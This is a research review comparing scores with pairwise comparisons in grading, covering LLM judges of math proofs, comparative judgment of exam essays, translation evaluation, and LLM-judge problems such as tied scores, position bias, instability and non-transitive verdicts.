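Graders of mathematical proofs need to know whether each proof is correct, so they use a rubric that lists the steps a solution needs and the points each is worth. Language models can apply a rubric well when they don't have to check much mathematics themselves.

MathArena's LLM judge agrees with the correct verdict on 99.65% of responses when it only has to compare a final answer with a known one. In another test, models are given false statements to prove. The judge gives 0 points for claiming a proof and 3 for recognizing that the statement is false, without having to check the proof. It agreed with a person on 95 of 100 responses, and the person was wrong in three of the five disagreements. For separate yes-or-no rubric items, *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports 89.3% agreement between a small LLM judge and people.

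Model judges do worse on whole proofs. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, had 48 experts score more than 1,300 proofs of university-level problems. The experts passed 67.7% of them, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 was less lenient than Llama but still gave higher average scores than the experts. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave three cheap judges a correct proof and a rubric for each olympiad problem. Even among the proofs that all three accepted, human graders had failed about one in seven.

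Student work is even harder to grade. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with expert graders on 224 real high school exam answers and 224 solutions by language models.

| Grader | Same score, students | Off by 2+ points, students | Same score, LLM solutions | Off by 2+ points, LLM solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second person (50 answers) | 82.0% | 0% | – | – |
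| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 57.8% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 67.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 51.6% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 37.4% | 43.4% |

The close agreement between people suggests that vague rubrics weren't the main problem. In 26 of the 64 cases where Gemini was off by at least 2 points, the main problem was that it misjudged the severity of an error, often giving partial credit the student hadn't earned. These judges are older than the models that now lead MathArena, so current models may do better.

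LLM judges can also be too strict. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants agreed on the quality of 86.7% of solutions, but the LLM agreed with the graduate assistants on only 67.3%. The LLM often found real mistakes but penalized them too heavily, and it sometimes marked students down for not using the instructor's method. Because some judges are too lenient and others too strict, a developer can't correct every judge by raising the pass mark.

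Rubrics can be flawed. When Dekoninck and colleagues graded proofs from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a language model wrote the first rubrics, and most needed major revisions. Some rubrics did not allow for minor variations on valid solutions. Even after the revisions, small wording problems misled the judges, so people reviewed every solution.

To avoid relying on judges, MathArena now asks models to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The verdict is absolute and doesn't depend on a judge's leniency. But the method works only for problems that people can state in Lean, and MathArena limits its test to those whose proofs models can reasonably formalize.

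## Does the gain come from comparing, or from combining many judgments?

If seeing two essays together makes people more accurate, a person's direct choice between them should be right more often than a choice based on that person's separate scores. But comparative judgment also collects many verdicts on each essay and removes differences in leniency between judges. If those steps explain its success, scores should do just as well when researchers combine many for each essay and adjust for leniency. Experiments with crowd workers mostly support the explanation that seeing essays together helps, while experiments with trained examiners mostly support the explanation that the gain comes from combining and adjusting judgments.

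### Crowd workers are better at comparing

Shah and colleagues' theorem shows when comparisons give better estimates than scores. They also ran seven experiments, each with 100 participants, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Some participants answered every question with a number, and others saw the same questions in pairs and chose the one with the larger answer. To compare the groups, the researchers turned the numbers into choices by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, counting ties as half an error.

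| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
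| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct answers, so for those tasks the figures show how often people disagreed with one another.

Both numbers in each pair came from the same person, so leniency canceled out, and the researchers counted each verdict separately. This study is therefore the most direct evidence that comparing itself reduces error. People's estimates put two distances in the wrong order almost as often as a coin flip would, but people asked which was longer were wrong only 17% of the time. Shah and colleagues concluded that people don't compare two things by scoring each and then checking which score is higher.

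The advantage was small in some tasks, though. The gap was smallest for rating taglines, the task most like judging a piece of writing. When Shah and colleagues then estimated the answers, comparisons gave better estimates only in the tasks where the comparisons had low enough error.

### Four items at a time

Best-worst scaling is a quicker way to collect comparisons. People see four items and pick the best and the worst. If they choose A as the best and D as the worst, then A ranks above B, C and D, and B and C rank above D. These two choices give the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except B and C.

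Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, used best-worst scaling to measure how positive 3,207 English words and short phrases are. A term's score was the share of times people picked it as most positive minus the share of times they picked it as most negative. The researchers also had people rate the same terms from −4 to 4, and collected about 64,000 answers with each method.

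The researchers then split each set of answers into random halves, scored the terms from each half separately, and checked how well the two rankings agreed. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The gap was much larger for positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlations were 0.79 and 0.17. When people rated a term again minutes or days later, they gave it a different number 37% of the time.

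However, the researchers matched the number of answers, and each best-worst answer covers four terms. In each half of the data, people rated a term 10 times but saw it in about 40 best-worst questions. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability that ratings would have with $k$ times as many of them, if their reliability is now $r$:

$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

With $k = 4$, it gives these predictions:

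| Terms | Ratings | Four times as many ratings (predicted) | Best-worst scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| All phrases with a negation | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Negative phrases with a negation | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Positive phrases with a word like "might" | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Positive phrases with a negation | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.79 |

The calculation is rough because the formula wasn't designed for rank correlations. But it suggests that most of the advantage comes from people seeing each term more often. The clear exception is the group of 83 positive phrases with a negation, where comparing itself seems to have helped. Perhaps people can't decide whether "nothing wrong" is neutral or mildly positive, but can easily see that it is more positive than "wrong".

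The smaller samples fit this explanation too. Best-worst scaling reached a correlation of 0.95 with 30% as many answers as ratings, but people still saw each term about 12 times, compared with 10 for ratings. Words are so short that seeing them repeatedly adds little time, so best-worst scaling may still be faster, but Kiritchenko and Mohammad didn't measure how long either method took.

### Comparisons rebuilt from marks

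Reading time matters much more for essays. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher (2018) tested whether examiners gain anything from seeing two essays together. They used 150 essays of about 500 words each from an English exam for 16-year-olds. In one earlier study, 16 examiners had compared random pairs of these essays, with each essay appearing in about 13 comparisons. In another, 17 different examiners had each marked all 150.

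For each comparison, Benton and Gallacher replaced the judge with a marker. If judge 10 had compared essays 108 and 20, they looked up the marks that marker 10 had given them. The essay with the higher mark won, and a random draw settled ties. They then used the Bradley-Terry model to turn both the real and the rebuilt comparisons into scores. Both sets had the same pairs and the same number of verdicts. The main difference was that one group of examiners had chosen between essays while the other had marked them individually.

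The researchers judged the scores by how well they predicted the same students' English coursework and results in a separate literature qualification. They adjusted the "scaled" marks so that every examiner had the same average and spread.

| Method | Judgments per essay | Examiner minutes per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 1 | 7 | 0.482 | 0.540 |
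| One mark, scaled | 1 | 7 | 0.512 | 0.576 |
| Two marks, scaled | 2 | 14 | 0.577 | 0.646 |
| Real comparisons, random pairs | 13.4 | 23.5 | 0.572 | 0.611 |
| Comparisons rebuilt from marks | 13.4 | 93.8 | 0.562 | 0.650 |
| Average of all marks | 17 | 119 | 0.660 | 0.740 |

The rebuilt comparisons predicted coursework slightly worse than the real ones and literature slightly better. With only about 125 students, neither difference means much. Benton and Gallacher concluded that there is "nothing magical about placing two essays next to each other". The real comparisons should have had an advantage, because the examiners who made them had experience with this exam paper and the markers had none.

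Real comparisons beat a single mark, but scaling the marks closed a third of the gap for coursework and half of it for literature, and adding a second mark closed the rest.

Turning the exam marks into wins and losses discarded much of their information. The rebuilt comparisons drew on marks from about 13 examiners per essay, yet they predicted coursework no better than two scaled marks.

Examiners took 3.5 minutes to compare a pair of essays, or 1.75 minutes per essay. Marking an essay took about 7 minutes, an estimate based on what examiners recalled in a questionnaire. Comparing therefore produced equally useful judgments in about a quarter of the time. But it required so many judgments that the whole exercise took longer than marking every essay three times, and the comparisons predicted other results only about as well as marking twice.

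Comparing essays seems unlikely to have rewarded different qualities from marking them here. The comparison scores correlated at 0.80 with the average marks, close to the 0.85 that Benton and Gallacher expected if both measured the same skills and only the comparisons contained error. Comparing also did not favor long essays more than marking did.

Benton and Gallacher had improved marks by adding statistics. Jones (2025), in *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics*, instead reanalyzed published studies of comparative judgment using raw scores in place of the statistical model. Reliability and validity fell in only about one fifth of cases, so the model can't be the main reason comparative judgment usually works. But this doesn't show that comparing makes people more accurate, because raw scores from comparisons still combine many verdicts on each piece of work and need no correction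 for leniency.

### One judgment at a time

Gill (2022), in *The concurrent validity of Comparative Judgement outcomes compared with marks*, tested single judgments, which removes any benefit from combining them. Gill used 20 data sets in which examiners had compared pairs of exam scripts, along with the scripts' original marks. For each pair, Gill checked whether the examiner's choice or the higher mark was the better guide to which student had done better on other papers in the same subject.

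Marks were the better guide to students' other results in 16 of the 20 data sets. In 517 comparisons of English language scripts, for example, the difference in those results correlated at 0.66 with marks and 0.57 with direct choices. Marks did better even though the two marks usually came from different examiners, who could differ in leniency. The 20 data sets aren't independent, however, because many use the same exam papers. Three of the four exceptions came from a single geography paper.

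This is nearly the opposite of what Shah and colleagues found. One reason may be that trained examiners don't always compare when researchers ask them to. Leech and Chambers (2022), in *How do judges in Comparative Judgement exercises make their judgements?*, watched ten examiners rank physical education scripts in packs of four while thinking aloud. Although they had been told not to re-mark the scripts, three did so, adding up the points for each script, and one of those three never referred to the other scripts. Seven of the ten consulted the mark scheme.

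If examiners reach a comparison by marking both scripts, the two methods should give similar results. Adding up points is easier on a paper with many short answers, like this one, than on an essay. But the observations show that Shah and colleagues' conclusion about how people compare doesn't apply to everyone.

### Three quick marks

Benton and Gallacher suggested that examiners might mark much faster with a simpler mark scheme, making it affordable to have several people mark each essay. Walland and Benton (2026) tried this with ten examiners in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*. The same ten and five others also compared pairs of essays. Under the usual mark scheme, examiners choose a level for each skill and then an exact mark within that level. In the quick version they chose only the levels, from 0 to 6 for content and organization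 and from 0 to 4 for technical accuracy, which added up to a score out of ten. Walland and Benton measured how well each method predicted the student's mark for a similar essay in another exam.

| Method | Examiner hours per 1,000 essays | Correlation with the other essay |
|---|---|---|
| One detailed mark | 149 | 0.60–0.64 |
| Two quick marks | 104 | 0.68 |
| Three quick marks | 157 | 0.71 |
| Five quick marks | 261 | 0.73 |
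| Four comparisons | 122 | 0.61 |
| Six comparisons | 183 | 0.66 |
| Ten comparisons | 304 | 0.71 |
| About 19 comparisons | 568 | 0.74 |

The average of three quick marks, with no correction for leniency, predicted the other essay as well as ten comparisons did. The ten comparisons took nearly twice as long in total, although each one was faster, at 1.8 minutes per essay against 3.1 for a quick mark.

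Each method used a different set of 150 essays, because examiners would have worked faster on essays they had already read. The differences in prediction between quick marks and comparisons weren't statistically significant, so the main argument for quick marks is that they take less time. The other essay's score was an ordinary mark, which might have favored marking over comparison. But in follow-up research, comparisons predicted the other essay's score no better when that score also came from comparisons.

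Ranking more essays at once didn't help. When examiners sorted packs of ten essays from best to worst, the correlation was only 0.64, even with each essay appearing in seven or eight packs. That may be partly because these essays were harder to predict from, since their detailed marks had the lowest correlation of the three sets.

### Why adaptive pairing inflates reliability

Comparative judgment's reputation for extremely high reliability, often above 0.9, comes partly from adaptive pairing, in which software uses the results so far to pair essays that seem similar in quality. Alastair Pollitt, who introduced comparative judgment to educational assessment, made an influential claim that it is more reliable than marking with criteria. He based this claim on a study that used adaptive pairing.

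Researchers usually calculate reliability from the estimated scores. If $V$ is the variance of those scores and $E$ is the average squared error that the model reports for them, then

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{V - E}{V}$$

With $V = 4$ and $E = 1$, reliability is 0.75. If the distances between essays double while $E$ stays the same, $V$ becomes 16 and reliability rises to 0.94, although the judges are no more accurate.

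Adaptive pairing can stretch the scores in this way. Suppose two essays are equally good, but one wins its first few comparisons by luck and the other loses. The software then pairs the lucky essay with other early winners and the unlucky one with other early losers. A few direct comparisons would show that the two are equal, but the software is now unlikely to pair them. The model instead estimates the gap between them from chains of comparisons between neighbors, and early luck can make that gap look large. The model also reports small errors, because it treats comparisons between similar essays as highly informative.

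*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) reports simulations that produced reliabilities above 0.8 from random data, where there was no quality to measure. Benton and Gallacher's analysis of 150 essays shows similarly inflated reliability with real judges. Reported reliability was 0.97 with adaptive pairing and 0.72 with random pairing, but the adaptive scores predicted students' other results slightly worse. Their correlations were 0.512 with coursework and 0.578 with literature, compared with 0.572 and 0.611 for random pairing. In *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017), judges compared every possible pair within a subset of the essays, so the software had no pairs to choose. Reliability fell from the adaptive figure of 0.97 to 0.82.

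Pairing similar essays is still a good idea in principle, since close comparisons give the most information. The problem is using the same noisy results both to choose the pairs and to calculate reliability. A safer test would have two separate groups of judges score the same essays, each with its own pairings, and measure how well their scores agree, because chance errors would differ between the groups. According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), one company has made its pairing less adaptive because of these concerns, and No More Marking, the largest platform for comparative judgment, stopped developing its own adaptive method.

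### Side-by-side scoring in machine translation

Researchers in machine translation have switched between scores and comparisons several times. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) describes how an annual competition between translation systems changed its methods. In 2006, people rated translations on 5-point scales. A year later, the organizers had them rank five translations at a time, hoping for better agreement. In 2016 they changed to scores from 0 to 100, which were reliable if each translation got at least 15. But as the systems improved, excellent human translations began to score below machine ones. Since 2021, experts have marked each error and its severity, and the errors determine the score.

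Song and colleagues had the same professional translators evaluate translations in three ways. The translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or just chose the better of two. The table shows how much they agreed about which translation was better, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| | Errors in one translation | Errors in two, side by side | Choice between two |
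|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |

Choosing between two translations hardly improved agreement among the translators compared with marking errors in one translation at a time. They agreed most when they saw both translations and marked the errors in each. But choosing cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time, and all three methods put the systems in the same order in nine of ten pairs.

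Seeing two translations together also made people more consistent. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked it in both of them 67.5% of the time if they saw the translations side by side, compared with 26.8% if they saw them one at a time. But consistency also rose to 46.9% for translations they never saw together, so about half the improvement can't come from seeing the two translations together. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing sharpened the translators' standards in general. Practice could also explain it, because the translators had done the one-at-a-time task a year earlier.

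*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by using all its conditions in the same study, in random order. Professional translators marked errors and gave each English-to-Japanese translation a score from 0 to 100, with one to four translations on the screen. With three on the screen, the average time per paragraph fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, partly because translators had to read the original less often. The average difference between two translators' scores fell from 20 points to 17. But translators were no more consistent with themselves when they scored the same translation twice.

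These were absolute scores, so seeing the alternatives can help people even when they don't have to pick a winner. Seeing them also introduced a small bias. A translation scored about half a point lower when a stronger one was on the screen. Other changes can help just as much. In a separate trial that showed one translation at a time, clearer instructions and a scale with labeled ranges reduced the average difference between translators from 15.9 points to 13.4.

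### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the explanation is how well people know the scale. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, scoring added 4 percentage points of error for people's ages, which people are used to estimating. It added 29 points for distances between cities and 11 points for the pitch of piano notes, which participants had to give as a frequency. Someone who doesn't know what 440 hertz sounds like can still hear which of two notes is higher.

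Training and a mark scheme can make an unfamiliar scale usable. Gill describes an earlier experiment, run with the assessment researcher Tom Bramley, in which examiners had to assign grades without a mark scheme. They judged scripts more accurately by comparing them than by grading them. Comparing thus seems to lose its advantage when examiners have a mark scheme, probably because the scheme gives them a stable standard to compare each script with. That fits Laming's view that scoring is also a form of comparison.

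The tasks also differ in how easy it is to compare two items. Two circles fit on one screen and only their size matters, whereas two essays differ in many ways and an examiner has to remember the first while reading the second. Translations are in between, because both versions follow the same original and noticing an error in one can help a reader spot the same error in the other.

The studies' results also differ because some hold the number of judgments constant and others hold the time spent constant. Per judgment, crowd workers were more accurate when comparing than when scoring, while examiners were about as accurate or somewhat less. Per hour, the result depends on how long scoring takes. In Walland and Benton's data, comparisons were about as good as detailed marks for the same examiner time, but clearly worse than quick marks. None of this research supports a general rule that people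 judge better by comparing. Comparing is most likely to help when judges have little training, the scale means little to them and the items are short.

### An experiment that would settle it

No study has yet separated the effect of seeing two outputs from the effect of having to choose between them, while also controlling for training and time. An experiment could do this by assigning judges at random to one of three tasks:

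| Task | What the judge sees | What the judge gives |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | One output at a time | A score for each |
| Joint scores | Two outputs together | A score for each |
| Choice | Two outputs together | The better one |

The researchers would turn each judge's scores into choices between the same pairs, so that leniency cancels out as it did for Shah and colleagues. If joint scores were more accurate than separate ones, the benefit would come from seeing the alternative. If choices were more accurate than joint scores, the benefit would come from not having to use a scale. Half the judges in each group should have training and a detailed mark scheme. If the explanation above is right, the advantage of choosing would shrink or disappear for the trained judges.

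To measure accuracy and not just agreement, the researchers would need outputs whose order they know in advance, such as translations to which they have added errors of different severity. They would also need about 1,700 independent verdicts for each task and level of training to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 76% and 80% accuracy at the 5% significance level.

Finally, they would give each group the same number of paid hours and combine all the choices or scores it produced. If individual choices were more accurate than individual scores, but scores gave the better final ranking, both explanations would be partly right. Comparing would make each judgment more accurate, but a score would contain enough extra information to make up for its larger error.

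## Do language-model judges lose information when they score?

LLM judges that score each answer in a separate call avoid the sequence effects found in people, but their scores cluster on a few values. Sood found that GPT-4.1-nano gave the same score to most of the answers in a sample, and that GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 available scores.

If a language-model judge gives two answers the same score, either it can't tell them apart or it detects a difference that the score doesn't show. A researcher can investigate this by having the same model compare the answers directly, or by looking at the probabilities it assigned to each possible score.

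### Four answers with the same score

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Arena. Llama-3.3-70B generated three of the answers, and a larger Llama model generated the fourth. The data included a reference score from 0 to 1 for each answer, which Landesberg used to measure quality.

GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but much of that came from differences between prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27. On 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the top score, so a system that kept the highest-scoring answer had to pick among them at random.

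Landesberg measured the cost of this as recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge's picks achieve:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of the best answers} - \text{quality of random picks}}$$

In one of Landesberg's examples, four answers have reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the system picks one at random and gets 0.74 on average, so recovery is zero. If only the first two share the top score, the average is 0.80 and recovery is about 37%.

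A judge that gives all four answers the same score can still produce scores that correlate strongly with quality across prompts. Suppose the four answers to a second prompt are each 0.6 lower in quality than their counterparts for the first, and the judge gives every answer to the first prompt 80 and every answer to the second 20. The correlation between score and quality across the eight answers is 0.96, but the scores don't help choose among the answers to either prompt.

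GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, recovery rose to 67.2% and the overall correlation to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at ordering the original four answers. A test with such easy cases can therefore make a judge look much better than it is at choosing among similar answers.

Rescaling the scores doesn't help either. Landesberg adjusted five judges' scores to fit the reference scores more closely without changing their order. Overall correlations rose by about 23% on average, but recovery hardly changed, because tied answers stayed tied.

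### The same pairs, compared directly

Landesberg then showed GPT-5 7,000 pairs of answers and asked which was better, with a tie allowed.

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy, counting a tie as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

The most informative cases are the 3,662 pairs in which GPT-5 had given both answers the same score but the reference scores differed. When GPT-5 compared the answers directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, and its accuracy was 78.5%. Accuracy rose from 66.3% when the gap in reference scores was small to 94.1% when it was large. GPT-5 had therefore given equal scores to many answers that it could rank correctly when it saw them together. About 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately bad answer, so the overall recovery figures are higher than they would be in typical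 use.

The results were less favorable to comparison when each prompt had four answers. Comparing every pair then takes six comparisons, while scoring takes four calls with less text in each. Landesberg ran both methods on the same prompts and simulated a smaller set of comparisons that used no more tokens (the units of text that models process) than scoring did.

| Judge | Recovery from scores | From all six comparisons | From comparisons with the same token budget |
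|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (100 prompts) | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 (40 prompts) | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

Making all six comparisons used more than twice as many tokens as scoring and still led to worse picks. In an earlier analysis with four answers, comparisons led to better picks, with a recovery of 51.3% versus 20.7% for scores, but almost none of the prompts had a full set of comparisons. The samples in the stricter test are small, and GPT-5's scores did far better there than in the main experiment. Landesberg concluded that the benefit of comparing depends on the judge and the setting.

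The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of format. When five judges scored answers to the same 500 prompts, recovery with scores alone was 69.4% for GPT-5.2, 47.7% for Claude Sonnet 4, 43.6% for GPT-4.1-mini, 23.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 18.6% for Llama-3.3-70B. These figures measure agreement with the reference scores, which Landesberg describes as only a proxy for true quality.

### Averaging over the scores a judge might have given

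Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each number it could write next. Developers usually take the most probable number and ignore the rest. Suppose a judge scores two answers from 1 to 9, with these probabilities:

| | 7 | 8 | 9 | Most probable score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 30% | 60% | 10% | 8 | 7.8 |
| Answer B | 5% | 60% | 35% | 8 | 8.3 |

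The reported scores tie, but the judge gave B a much better chance of a 9. The mean keeps this information by weighting each score $k$ by its probability:

$$\bar{s} = \sum_k k\,P(k)$$

Wang and colleagues proved that the mean of a judge's score distribution can separate answers whose most probable scores tie. The mean still loses some information, because it is 8 both when the judge puts all its probability on 8 and when it splits it evenly between 7 and 9.

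*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* tested four judges on pairs of answers for which people had already identified the better one. The mean of a judge's score distribution was more accurate than its most probable score in 92 of 120 cases. On the RewardBench benchmark, when judges scored each answer separately, using the mean raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Penalizing answers that had a substantial chance of a low score raised GPT-4o's accuracy slightly further, to 88.4%.

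A finer scale alone didn't give the same benefit. When the scale had 99 points instead of 9, GPT-4o's most probable scores tied on 20% of pairs, up from 17%, and accuracy fell to 81.7%. When the researchers instead rounded GPT-4o's mean score to the nearest of the 99 points, only 3% of pairs tied and accuracy was 86.5%.

Wang and colleagues tested whether combining averaging with a 100-point scale would make scores agree better with direct comparisons. The share of pairs on which the two methods conflicted fell from 23.32% to 14.89% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 27.95% to 22.60% for GPT-4o. Most of the conflicts remained, so coarse scores explain only part of the disagreement.

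Averaging helps less if the judge writes out its reasoning before scoring. After reasoning that an answer is good but incomplete, for example, the judge may put nearly all the probability on the one score that fits. On RewardBench, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's score probabilities fell from 0.103 without reasoning to 0.039 with it, on a scale converted to 0–1. Llama-3.1-8B's mean scores were right 79.3% of the time without reasoning but 72.7% with it. Averaging may therefore add little for newer judges that always reason first.

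Some developers also don't have access to the probabilities. For this reason, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) limited their method in *Who can we trust?* to models with public weights. Developers without access can instead ask for a score several times and average the results. In one of Landesberg's tests, averaging five scores per answer reduced the share of prompts with a tie at the top from 99% to 29%. But accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so breaking a tie often didn't mean finding the better answer.

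### Favorite numbers

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini answer benchmark questions and then score its own answers on 13 different scales, changing only the scale. After all results were converted to a range from 0 to 100, the average score for one set of open-ended prompts was 97.4 when the model used a scale from 0 to 5, but 93.3 when it used a scale from 0 to 100.

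GPT-5-mini tended to give the same few numbers even when they didn't fit the scale. On the scale from 0 to 5, it gave the top score to 78.9% of answers. In a separate test with an unusual scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 58.5% of answers a 7.0, which converts to

$$\frac{7.0 - 6.2}{7.2 - 6.2} \times 100 = 80$$

An answer that got full marks on one scale could therefore fall below a pass mark of 90 on the other. On average across the benchmarks, 81.5% of scores on this unusual scale differed by more than 10 points from the same answer's score on the ordinary 0–100 scale. The figure was only 14–16% for scales of the same width that ended in a whole number, so the problem is mostly where the scale ends rather than how narrow it is.

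Kim and colleagues reduced the problem by telling the judge to give the maximum score to any fully correct or excellent answer. For mathematics problems scored on the scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the share of scores that differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0–5 scale fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. For open-ended prompts, it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because it is less clear which answers are excellent.

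How much scores change with the scale also depends on the judge. When the researchers switched from the 0–5 scale to one from 0.74 to 1.48, 12.7% of GPT-5.4's scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's. These figures don't measure accuracy, and a shift common to all answers wouldn't affect best-of-n selection.

### Verdicts that depend on the order

Comparisons have faults besides any extra weight they give to distractor features. The best known is position bias, in which the order of the outputs affects the verdict. Developers usually ask the judge for a verdict in both orders and count the pair as a tie if the verdict changes.

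*Pair Difficulty Matters* tested six small judges this way on reading passages that teachers had compared for readability. Five of the judges kept the same verdict on 76–84% of pairs when the order changed. The sixth, Gemma-3-4B, did so on only 22%.

A judge can also favor the first position on one task and the second on another. When GPT-5.4-mini gave inconsistent verdicts, it chose the first text 97% of the time for the reading passages but only 3% of the time for student essays. A developer therefore can't use the position bias measured on one task to correct a judge's verdicts on every other task.

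Most of the inconsistent verdicts involved texts of similar quality. GPT-5.4-mini was consistent on 66% of the closest quarter of the passage pairs and on 96% of the quarter that were furthest apart. *Pair Difficulty Matters* argues that errors on close pairs do little harm to a ranking. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log probabilities of the two possible verdicts differ by exactly the gap in quality:

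$$\ln P(A \text{ beats } B) - \ln P(B \text{ beats } A) = q_A - q_B$$

With a quality gap of 0.1, A should win 52.5% of the time, so a win for B is not surprising and barely affects the estimated qualities. With a gap of 3, A should win 95% of the time, so a win for B is strong evidence of an error.

The experiment fits this argument. Gemma-3-4B's ranking of the passages correlated at 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, about the same as the 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78% of pairs. Across all 12 combinations of judge and text set, ranking accuracy correlated strongly with consistency on the furthest pairs (0.90) but only weakly with consistency on the closest pairs (0.25). But these rankings average many comparisons of each text. If a system chooses between two answers with a single comparison, position bias can decide the result.

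### Asking the same question fifty times

A verdict can also change when a developer repeats the question. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared 29 pairs of strong answers 50 times each, with the order varying at random. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict for that pair. For a pair with this average rate and no ties, two runs would disagree about 24% of the time.

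Most of the instability came from a minority of pairs. The median rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but 28% of pairs were above 20%, and one reached 56%. Because the answer order varied, these figures combine random variation with position bias. GPT-4o-mini, which had written answer A every time, favored it on 21 of the 29 questions. The paper treats this as evidence of position bias but acknowledges that the judge may have been favoring its own work.

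Setting the models' temperature to zero lowered the average rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Repeated voting also helped. A single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts about 87% of the time, and a majority of 11 matched it 95% of the time. But rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

Scores were also unstable, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 when the same judges scored one answer repeatedly on a 10-point scale. If the true gap between two answers is 0.36 points, the average for GPT-4.1-mini, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of about 0.85, and the worse answer gets the higher score about a third of the time. The forced verdicts on nearly equal answers are therefore no less stable than single scores would be, and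 they are misleading mainly because they don't show how small the gap is.

These were two small models from one company, and the researcher deliberately chose closely matched answers, so the rates are probably higher than for typical pairs. Even with a tie option, a judge may not declare a tie when answers are equal. GPT-5 had that option in Landesberg's comparisons but used it on only 3.9% of pairs.

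### Cycles

If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, its verdicts form a cycle, and no ranking can match all three. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for cycles in judges' comparisons of three models' answers to the same instruction. As the judge, GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles on about 4% of instructions when one model was clearly weaker than the other two, and on 8.5% when all three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced them on 21–23% of instructions, regardless of how much the models differed in strength. Flipping a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cycles.

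Position bias causes only some of these contradictions. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts sometimes contradicted one another even when each verdict stayed the same after the two outputs were swapped. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge's criteria vary between pairs. For example, it might choose A over B for accuracy, B over C for clarity, and C over A for detail.

Such inconsistencies can affect rankings that compare every model with one baseline. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models 20 times, using each as the baseline once. On average, only 61% of the models had the same position in two of these rankings. When they instead compared every model with every other and fitted the Bradley-Terry model, the ranking agreed slightly better with Arena's. With a correction for answer length, the correlation was 0.964, up from 0.950.

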